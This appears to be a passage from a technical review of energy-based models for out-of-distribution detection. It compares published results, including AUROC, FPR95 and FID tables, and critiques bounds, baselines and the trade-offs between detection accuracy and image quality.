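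The training loss includes two added penalties. The first is the variance of the output vector's length across nodes, divided by the average length, which makes the output vectors similar in length. The second is the variance of the sum of the outputs across nodes, divided by the average sum, which discourages shifts in the outputs.

If every output vector had length M, the energy would have a lower bound. For C classes, Yang and colleagues give this bound as −log C − M/√C, which is too high. With two classes and M = 10, their bound is about −7.76, but the outputs 10 and 0 have a lower energy, about −10. A valid bound is −log C − M, since no output can exceed M. In practice, the penalty only makes the lengths more similar, and M can still change during training.

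On three standard graphs with artificially altered structure, the penalties lowered the average FPR95 from 64.2% to 35.8% without training on outliers, and by 22.7 points with such training. The gain was only 2.7 points when the OOD nodes were papers published after the training period. Yang and colleagues suggest that these nodes' energies are too close to those of familiar nodes.

On the Cora graph, AUROC averaged over three kinds of OOD data was 94.4% with both penalties, 92.6% with only the length penalty, and 69.3% with only the penalty on sums. Wu and colleagues' method, which uses neither, reached roughly 91.3%. The length penalty alone therefore gives less than half of the improvement in AUROC, although it lowered FPR95 from about 47.6% to 32.1%, compared with 26.0% for both penalties. The penalty on sums made detection worse on its own but improved it when added to the length penalty.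 This is evidence that bounded scores help when detectors average them over neighbours, but it doesn't carry over directly to images, which a detector scores one at a time.

### Energies of classifier features

Another option is to fit a density to the features that a classifier computes just before its outputs. Lafon, Rambour and Thome (2024), in *Energy Correction Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start with a mixture of Gaussians, one for each class, and add an energy E_θ from a small network:

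p(z) ∝ exp(−E_θ(z)) · q(z),

where z is the feature vector and q is the mixture. They train E_θ by maximum likelihood with Langevin samples, so unlike the classifier's energy, this one has a loss that ties it to a density. The energy of the Gaussian part, as they write it, cannot fall below −log C for C classes. The network's part has no such floor, but a penalty on its square keeps it small.

The table gives averages over six OOD sets, in per cent, for the same classifier.

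| Detector | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy of the outputs | 32.6 | 91.8 | 74.3 | 79.0 |
| Gaussians alone | 35.1 | 93.3 | 66.2 | 81.3 |
| EBM alone | 31.3 | 93.5 | 76.4 | 78.9 |
| Gaussians with EBM correction | 32.4 | 93.7 | 65.0 | 81.9 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 32.9 | 93.7 | 70.7 | 82.0 |

The EBM alone works well on CIFAR-10 but fails on CIFAR-100 when the OOD images are textures and house numbers. Its FPR95 is 63.0%, compared with 27.0% with the Gaussians. Lafon and colleagues attribute this to sampling chains that can't move between separate clusters of features, which they also demonstrate on a toy dataset with nine clusters. Starting the chains from the Gaussian mixture covers all the clusters, but the correction improves only slightly on the Gaussians for CIFAR-100, and a simple nearest-neighbour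 distance does about as well on AUROC.

Lafon, Ramzi and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, apply the same kind of correction to the classifier's energy. On CIFAR-10, this lowered FPR95 by 3.2 points for OOD images close to the familiar classes and by 1.2 points for distant ones. They then combine the corrected classifier energy with corrected Gaussian energies, because the classifier's energy does better on the close images and the Gaussian energies do better on the distant ones.

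Burapacheep and Li change the classifier so that its energy has a floor by construction. They scale each feature vector z and each class vector μ_k to length 1 and use the energy

−τ · log Σ_k exp(μ_k · z/τ).

Each product μ_k · z lies between −1 and 1, so for 1,000 classes and τ = 0.05 the energy lies between −1.35 and 0.65. The energy provably equals −τ log p(z) plus a constant if the classes are equally common and the features of each class follow a particular bell-shaped distribution on the sphere. But the classifier's loss again depends only on the class probabilities. Multiplying all the class densities by the same function of z changes p(z) without changing those probabilities, so training doesn't test whether the features follow the assumed distributions.

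Their experiments also test the ordinary energy score on ImageNet. For OOD images far from the familiar classes, its average FPR95 was 38.39%, against 51.45% for confidence. On NINCO, whose images are closer to the familiar classes, it did worse than confidence, at 60.58% against 56.87%.

### Energy changes in vision-language models

The plain energy score does much worse than confidence in one test in *ΔEnergy* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The test uses CLIP, a model that maps images and captions to vectors. Each class's output is the similarity between the image and that class's caption, divided by a temperature of 0.01. A random 40% of the ImageNet classes serve as familiar classes, and the rest serve as OOD.

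Their score sets the highest similarity to zero and measures how much the energy rises. If p_max is the confidence and E₀ the original energy, the rise is

−log(1 − p_max + exp(E₀)).

When the highest similarity is 0.25, exp(E₀) is at most about 10^−11, so the rise depends almost entirely on confidence. The overall level of the outputs, which distinguishes the energy from confidence, nearly cancels. In practice Zhu and colleagues average the rises for the two most similar classes, so the result also depends on the second-highest probability.

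| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain energy | 76.72% | 76.94% |
| Confidence | 51.72% | 85.64% |
| Energy change | 46.40% | 87.10% |

Most of the gain over plain energy therefore comes from measuring something close to confidence. Zhu and colleagues prove that their score never has a higher false positive rate than confidence, but the proof holds only when the highest similarity is at most 0.01 × log 2, about 0.007. The similarity of 0.25 in the example is far above that limit.

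They then fine-tune the captions with "energy-based bound maximization", which they abbreviate as EBM. This method raises a lower bound on the change in energy of familiar images, but does not bound the energy itself.

### A test on plant diseases

Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained a small network to sort 15,675 photographs of apple leaves into four diseases and a healthy class, using 54% of the images for training. The OOD images were cars, textures and flowers. For the methods that need outliers, Shah used 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a set of images that ImageNet classifiers confidently misclassify. Shah set the energy margins to the median energies that the original classifier gave to familiar images and to outliers.

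| Detector | Cars, AUROC | Textures, AUROC | Flowers, AUROC | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 | 0.934 |
| Energy | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 | 0.934 |
| Separate yes/no output for each class | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 | 0.942 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 | 0.936 |
| Energy after fine-tuning | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 | 0.923 |
| Extra class for outliers | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.944 |

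The table shows almost no improvement from the unmodified energy score, although Shah calls the improvement "meaningful". The score's AUROC is close to chance on cars and below chance on flowers. Fine-tuning with margins makes a large difference, lowering FPR95 on flowers from 99.6% to 21.2%. The baseline figures may be unreliable. Elsewhere in the paper, confidence has an AUROC of 0.58 on flowers, which is almost exactly 1 minus the 0.415 in the table, as would happen if one of the two calculations had reversed the score.

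Fine-tuning also changed the network's features. On flowers, the distance to the five nearest training images in feature space had an AUROC of 0.81 before fine-tuning, so the original features already held information that was missing from the outputs. After fine-tuning, the AUROC was 0.98.

The best detector in the test adds a sixth class to the network, trained on the same 1,600 outliers, and doesn't use energy. Shah treats its result as an upper limit because it assumes labelled outliers are available from the start of training, but margin fine-tuning needs labelled outliers too. Adding the class requires retraining the network from its ImageNet weights, while margin fine-tuning can start from the existing classifier.

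## Detection accuracy and sample quality

A classifier's energy score only has to rank inputs, but a generative energy-based model also has to produce images, and the two tasks may require different energy functions. The survey *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* predicts that bounding the energy from below will improve detection but reduce sample quality. The normalised autoencoder seems to fit this prediction, since it is good at detecting house numbers as out-of-distribution inputs but generates poor images.

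### Why the two goals might conflict

One possible cause of poor samples is a limit on how fast the energy can change. A sharp photograph has a huge number of slightly flawed images close to it in pixel space. If the energy rises by at most 1 per unit of distance, a flawed copy at distance 1 keeps at least about 37% of the photograph's density, so an accurate sampler would mostly return flawed images. A lower bound on the energy doesn't have this effect by itself, because the energy can still rise at any rate above the bound.

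The sampler may also explain why a model can generate realistic images but detect out-of-distribution inputs poorly. Short chains can produce realistic images even when the energy function defines the wrong density, because the energy only needs a useful slope along the path the chains take. Detection also depends on having the right energy for images that the chains never visit.

The evidence for the first cause is weak. Du, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Contrastive Divergence Training of Energy-Based Model*, removed spectral normalization from Du and Mordatch's design because it limits the network's capacity. They could do so because they restored a term that earlier training had left out, which accounts for how changing the network's weights changes the negative samples. Without this term, the network often learns an energy that its sampler can't descend.

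Du and colleagues estimate the term in two parts. The first lowers the energy of the chain's end point by differentiating through the last Langevin step. The second keeps the samples varied by pushing each end point away from its nearest neighbour among 100 past samples. They also randomly alter images from the replay buffer, for example by recolouring or blurring them, so that chains can move between similar images.

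The model detected out-of-distribution inputs from SVHN and CIFAR-100 far better than Du and Mordatch's model did. Its images had better FID than those of earlier EBMs and came close to SNGAN's. The results show that a model can detect well without spectral normalization, but because several things changed at once, they don't show that spectral normalization had harmed detection or image quality.

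### Good images from a wrong energy

Kim and Ye (2022), in *Mitigating Out-of-Distribution Data Density Overestimation in Energy-Based Models*, examined how training with short chains can produce the wrong energy. They drew data equally from two narrow Gaussians, centred at −0.5 and 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The chains started from uniform noise and took 40 steps, with a gradient step ten times too large for the noise. After training, the end points of the chains matched the data almost perfectly, but the energy did not. Its valleys were too wide and unequally deep, and the model assigned much of the empty space a higher density than half of the region that holds the data.

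The excessive step size explains the width. A chain whose gradient step is ρ times too large behaves as if the energy were ρ times larger. If the chains otherwise converge, training can settle at a density proportional to p(x)^(1/ρ), where p is the data density. With ρ = 10, one of these Gaussians would then have a standard deviation of 0.158 instead of 0.05. This error alone would not affect the AUROC, because raising a density to a positive power preserves the ranking of inputs.

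The unequal depth of the valleys affects the ranking. Short chains get stuck in the valley where they start, so the number of samples in a valley hardly depends on its depth, and training does little to correct that depth.

The two errors together are worse than either alone. Suppose the left valley is deeper by 1. Points within 1.4 standard deviations of its centre then have lower energy than the centre of the right valley if ρ = 1, and points within 4.5 standard deviations do if ρ = 10. Almost no data lie more than 3 standard deviations from a centre, so with ρ = 10 a nearly empty band on each side of the left valley has lower energy than everything in the right one. A replay buffer didn't help in this experiment. The buffer came to match the data, but chains that started in one valley stayed there.

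For images, Kim and Ye add an argument based on where chains begin. The chains start from noise images whose 3,072 values are uniform between −1 and 1, and almost all such images have lengths between 31 and 33. A mid-grey image has length 0 and a black one 55.4. Training corrects the energy around these noise images, near the data and along the paths between them, but the energy can take any value elsewhere.

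With uniform noise, the shell holds nearly all the volume of the input space, so Kim and Ye are wrong to call it very small in that case. Their argument still works if the images that a detector must reject lie away from the paths, as smooth images probably do.

An alternative to short chains is to spread a set of points evenly over the region where the model has density and weight each point by exp(−E). This reportedly gives much better detection on FashionMNIST.

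### Training between two bounds

A generator network can replace the chains, but it gives only a lower bound on the negative log-likelihood. The bound is too low by exactly KL(g‖p), where g is the generator's density and p is the model, so training that minimises it may simply make KL(g‖p) larger. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Bounds all around*, therefore add an upper limit on KL(g‖p) and minimise the sum. Up to a constant, the added term is

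M · average of ‖∇ₓE(x) + ∇ₓ log g(x)‖² over generated samples.

The term is zero when the energy has the same slope as −log g at every sample. Suppose the generator produces a standard Gaussian and the energy is x²/(2s²). The average squared difference between the two slopes is then (1/s² − 1)², which is 0 for s = 1 and 9 for s = 0.5. At s = 0.5, KL(g‖p) is 0.81, so M times this average is an upper bound on the KL for any M above 0.09.

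In the theory, M depends on the size of the region that the generator covers, but this size is unknown for images. Geng and colleagues also measure the slopes in the generator's code space, which means dividing by s₁², where s₁ is the smallest factor by which the generator stretches a change in its code. They treat M/s₁² as a single number and set it by hand.

For generating images, Geng and colleagues set M/s₁² to 0.001 divided by the code length, which is 128 on CIFAR-10. For detection they used 0.1 divided by the code length, because a larger value helps the energy estimate the density. The penalty was therefore 100 times stronger for the detector than for the image model. This suggests that the two goals conflict, but the paper gives no FID for the stronger penalty and no AUROC for the weaker one, so the size of the conflict is unknown.

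The following table compares their image and detection results. All the models use the same network designs and output a single unrestricted number, so none has a lower bound on its energy. The last row comes from the 2025 extension. WGAN-0GP is a generative adversarial network, and its score is the output of its critic, the network that learns to tell real images from generated ones. MEG and VERA are earlier EBMs with generators. EBM-0GP replaces the new penalty with a standard one that only discourages steep slopes.

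| Model | CIFAR-10, FID | SVHN, AUROC | CIFAR-100, AUROC | Anime faces, FID | Bedrooms, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN-0GP | 29.31 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 9.76 | 0.51 |
| MEG | 34.55 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 9.31 | 0.56 |
| VERA | 66.38 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 41.00 | 0.60 |
| EBM-0GP | 35.42 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 20.53 | 0.67 |
| Two-sided bounds, 2021 | 28.63 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 12.75 | 0.53 |
| Two-sided bounds, 2025 variant | 30.37 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 13.32 | 0.84 |

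On CIFAR-10, models that generate better images tend to be better at detecting house numbers as out-of-distribution, with a rank correlation of about 0.66. On anime faces, the three models that generate the best images are the three worst at detecting bedrooms, and the rank correlation is −0.6. Six models are too few to establish either pattern.

The generator makes the images and the energy network scores them, so either network can be good while the other is bad. A poor FID therefore means something different here than in a model that samples with Langevin steps.

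The critic's result casts doubt on using detection to test a model's density. The critic isn't trained to represent a density, and its loss is the lower bound on the negative log-likelihood without the generator's entropy. On toy data, Geng and colleagues found it useless as a density estimate. Yet on house numbers it beat every EBM in the table except the 2021 model. Learning to separate real images from a generator's flawed ones seems to be enough to do well on that test. Geng and colleagues advise readers to take the detection results "with a grain of salt".

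### The 2025 extension

Geng and colleagues later added a second way to compute each bound. One new method estimates the generator's entropy from how well another network can match codes to images. The other limits KL(g‖p) by adding noise to both distributions and comparing their slopes at every noise level. The variant in the table uses both new methods. On CIFAR-10, the four combinations of bounds had FIDs between 28.63 and 30.37, and none was clearly best. Detection accuracy differed far more, as the table shows for house numbers and bedrooms.

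The extension makes the evidence from the two penalty settings harder to interpret. It repeats the 2021 model's results, but describes 0.1 divided by the code length as working well across datasets, and also describes a schedule that shrinks the penalty a hundredfold during training. It is therefore unclear whether a single model could have produced both the FID of 28.63 and the AUROC of 0.88.

The weight on the generator's entropy gives a clearer sign that likelihood and image quality conflict. The theory calls for a weight of 1, but lowering it to 0.0001 improved the FID on CIFAR-10 from 45.08 to 28.63 with the original pair of bounds, and only from 33.13 to 29.31 with the noise-based upper bound. Better images therefore came from a looser bound on the likelihood. Geng and colleagues report no AUROC for the different weights, so the effect on detection is unknown.

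A larger version of the 2025 variant has a generator network as large as those in diffusion models. It lowered the FID on CIFAR-10 to 5.47 with a single pass through the generator, but it was not tested on detection.

### Stable chains, generation and detection in one model

Zhang, Tan and Ou (2023), in *Persistently trained, diffusion-assisted energy-based models*, want a trained model to have three properties. Long sampling chains that start from real images should stay realistic, chains that start from noise should produce realistic images, and the energy should be comparable between separate low-energy regions. They argue that no earlier training method achieves all three.

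The simplest example has 750 points near −2 and 250 near 2. A model trained with persistent contrastive divergence learned energy valleys with the right shapes, and chains that started from the data stayed in place. But the energy at −2, where most of the data lie, was much higher than at 2, and higher even than at 1, where there are no data. In other training runs, the valley at 2 could be the higher one.

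This happens because the chains never cross between valleys. Adding any constant to the energy throughout the left valley changes neither the slopes there nor the samples, so the training gradient stays zero. The energy at −2 should be log 3, or about 1.1, below the energy at 2, but training can't determine this difference.

A lower bound on the energy doesn't fix the relative heights of separate valleys, since a valley whose lowest energy is 5 satisfies the bound as well as one whose lowest energy is 0. The squared-energy penalty could fix them. Raising or lowering a whole valley changes only this term of the loss, which is smallest when the average energy in each valley is zero. That would put the valleys at about the same level, which suits a detector, although the levels wouldn't reflect how much of the data each valley holds.

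Zhang and colleagues instead help the chains move between energy valleys. They make increasingly noisy copies of each training image, as diffusion models do, and learn one energy U(x, t) for images x at every noise level t. The sampler alternates between updating the image at the current noise level with Langevin steps, each accepted or rejected by a Metropolis-Hastings test, and drawing a new noise level with probability proportional to exp(−U(x, t)). The valleys merge at high noise, so a chain can move up to a high noise level and return to a different valley. The noisy copies also serve as training data, so every level helps to shape the energy.

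The table shows their results on small greyscale images. The middle columns describe models of handwritten digits. The AUROCs are for models trained on clothing images (FashionMNIST) and tested on digits (MNIST), letters (EMNIST) and Japanese characters (KMNIST).

| Training method | Images from noise | Long chains from real images | MNIST | EMNIST | KMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent chains | Poor | Stable but distorted | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
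| Persistent chains, 5% restarted from noise | Good | Mostly collapse into the digit 1 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Diffusion recovery likelihood | Distorted | Stable, with added specks | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Diffusion-assisted EBM | Nearly realistic | Stable | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Glow | – | – | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Diffusion model | – | – | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

The diffusion-assisted model does well at both detection and generation, so the conflict between them in the first two rows seems to come from the sampler used in training. In those rows, restarting 5% of the chains from noise, as Du and Mordatch do, made poor samples good but took detection from good to worse than chance on two of the three test sets. Zhang and colleagues found that the energies of the model with restarts also spread over a range of about a million, which gives its short chains a steep slope to follow.

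Results for diffusion recovery likelihood, which learns to undo a little noise at a time, suggest the same pattern. The extension by Geng and colleagues has the best FID of any EBM on 64-by-64-pixel faces, at 5.98. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the method ranked digits as more familiar than clothing almost every time. These results come from different models, with different networks and datasets.

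The evidence for the diffusion-assisted model is limited to small greyscale images. Zhang and colleagues judge the generated images by eye and consider FID poorly suited to such data. The sampler also mixes less freely than intended. Once an image looks like a digit, its energies at different noise levels differ by hundreds. A gap of 200 makes the higher noise level about 10^−87 times as likely as the lower one, so the chain stays at low noise and the digit hardly changes.

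### A transformer energy-based model

The models described so far generate small images, but *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis*, published in 2026, trains an EBM on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. A fixed autoencoder first compresses each image to 4,096 numbers. A transformer then computes an energy at three depths and sums them. Training uses the contrastive loss with Du and Mordatch's penalty on squared energies, at strength α = 1. The penalty stops the energies from drifting but doesn't bound them from below. The negative samples come from 40 Langevin steps.

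The sampler multiplies the energy gradient by 500 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard multiplier for that noise level is 0.00125, so the chains behave as if the energy were 400,000 times larger. Smaller steps destabilised training because the network then had to produce very large gradients to move an image far enough in 40 steps.

Training also includes the missing term of Du and colleagues and a loss that makes the transformer's internal features resemble those of DINOv2, a large pretrained image network. The feature loss, which applies only to training images, lowered the FID from 42.8 to 19.9 in a smaller version of the model. Applying it to the negative samples as well gave an FID of 36.6.

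The full model reached an FID of 3.82, which the paper describes as the best so far for a large EBM that learns from its own negative samples. Its FID at 512 by 512 pixels was 8.24. For comparison, the table includes DiT, a diffusion transformer; SiT, a related model that learns a velocity; and SiT with the same kind of DINOv2 feature loss. The detection test uses ImageNet as the in-distribution data and measures AUROC on photographs of species (iNaturalist), textures and two sets of scenes.

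| Model | FID | iNaturalist | Textures | Places365 | SUN | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | 9.62 | 0.777 | 0.439 | 0.669 | 0.505 | 0.598 |
| SiT | 8.30 | 0.733 | 0.426 | 0.621 | 0.513 | 0.573 |
| SiT with DINOv2 features | 5.90 | 0.780 | 0.438 | 0.481 | 0.500 | 0.549 |
| Transformer EBM | 3.82 | 0.904 | 0.687 | 0.636 | 0.640 | 0.717 |

The FIDs are for sampling without guidance. Guidance pushes images towards their class, and with it the three diffusion-type models reach FIDs of 2.27, 2.06 and 1.42, much better than the EBM.

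Among these three models, those with better images have worse average detection, but this is weak evidence of a trade-off. SiT with DINOv2 features has a worse average than plain SiT almost entirely because of one test set, Places365, and it does better on iNaturalist. The transformer EBM has both the best images and the best average detection, although DiT beats it on Places365.

The EBM's detection score is its energy, which the network computes from the image in one pass, without a class label. A diffusion model does not output an energy, so the paper adds noise to the image at one level and measures the network's error in predicting the noise, or the velocity for SiT. On textures, all three diffusion-type models score below 0.5, so their prediction error is usually lower for textures than for ImageNet photographs. A more elaborate score might do better, since Li, Qin and colleagues detected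 out-of-distribution inputs well on smaller images with a geometric method that combines ten noise levels.

The DINOv2 features could explain the EBM's lead, because features from a strong image network are themselves useful for detection. An appendix addresses this with the third row of the table, where SiT with DINOv2 features detected no better than plain SiT. The paper concludes that the features alone don't account for the gap. This control is weak because the features may help an energy but do little for a noise-prediction error. Training the EBM without the feature loss and measuring its AUROC would answer the question, but the paper reports only the FID for that comparison. Class labels could also contribute to the lead. The EBM is given them for 85% of its training examples, and Elflein and colleagues found that labels help EBMs detect natural outliers.

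An average of 0.717 is also modest beside a classifier's energy score. Burapacheep and Li measured an average FPR95 of 38.39% for the ordinary energy score on ImageNet, with test images far from the familiar classes. If a ROC curve has no dents, the AUROC is at least

0.975 − FPR95/2,

which is the area under two straight lines that meet at the 95% threshold. Their figure therefore implies an average AUROC of at least 0.78. They used other test images, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a classifier which generates nothing detects better than the transformer EBM.

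The transformer EBM's FID also changes with the number of sampling steps, even though its energy and AUROC stay the same. The same trained network had an FID of 7.63 with 40 steps, 3.82 with 60 and 4.72 with 80. From 40 to 80 steps, the share of generated images that look realistic rose from 65% to 81%, while the share of real variety that they cover fell from 65% to 51%.

### FID and AUROC side by side

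The next table lists models with published results for both measures on CIFAR-10, ordered by FID.

| Model | Energy floor | FID | SVHN, AUROC | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive latent-variable model | Yes | 15.27 | 0.985 | 0.716 |
| Zeng's texture energy | Yes | 21.24 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Two-sided bounds, 2021 | No | 28.63 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| WGAN-0GP critic | No | 29.31 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
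| Two-sided bounds, 2025 variant | No | 30.37 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| MEG | No | 34.55 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| EBM-0GP | No | 35.42 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Du and Mordatch's EBM | No | 40.6 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| VERA | No | 66.38 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

In the table, models that generate better images usually also detect out-of-distribution inputs better, with rank correlations of about 0.8 for SVHN and 0.7 for CIFAR-100. The two models with energies bounded from below have the best images and the best detection results on SVHN. This counts against the prediction that a lower bound must reduce sample quality, but it isn't evidence that the bound helps, because both models also differ from the rest in architecture and training. The small networks in the rows from Geng and colleagues would probably do worse than a larger one, whether or not its energy was bounded.

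The individual scores are uncertain too. *Learning Energy-based Model via Dual-MCMC Teaching* (2023) lists VERA with an AUROC of 0.83 on SVHN, against 0.62 in the table. Geng and colleagues say they could not reproduce VERA's published performance. The same 2023 paper reports AUROCs of 0.94, 0.64 and 0.85 on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and faces for its own EBM. These scores are competitive with those of both models whose energies are bounded from below.

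Comparing models can hide a conflict between detection accuracy and sample quality, because a better network may improve both while a setting within it still favours one over the other. The signs of a conflict in this section all come from such settings, namely the penalty strength in the two-sided method and the starting points of the chains in the test by Zhang and colleagues. Zemouri's choice of checkpoint had a similar effect. The larger squared-norm model of Lee and colleagues, with an FID of 8.61, can't show whether the two measures conflict because it has no detection result.
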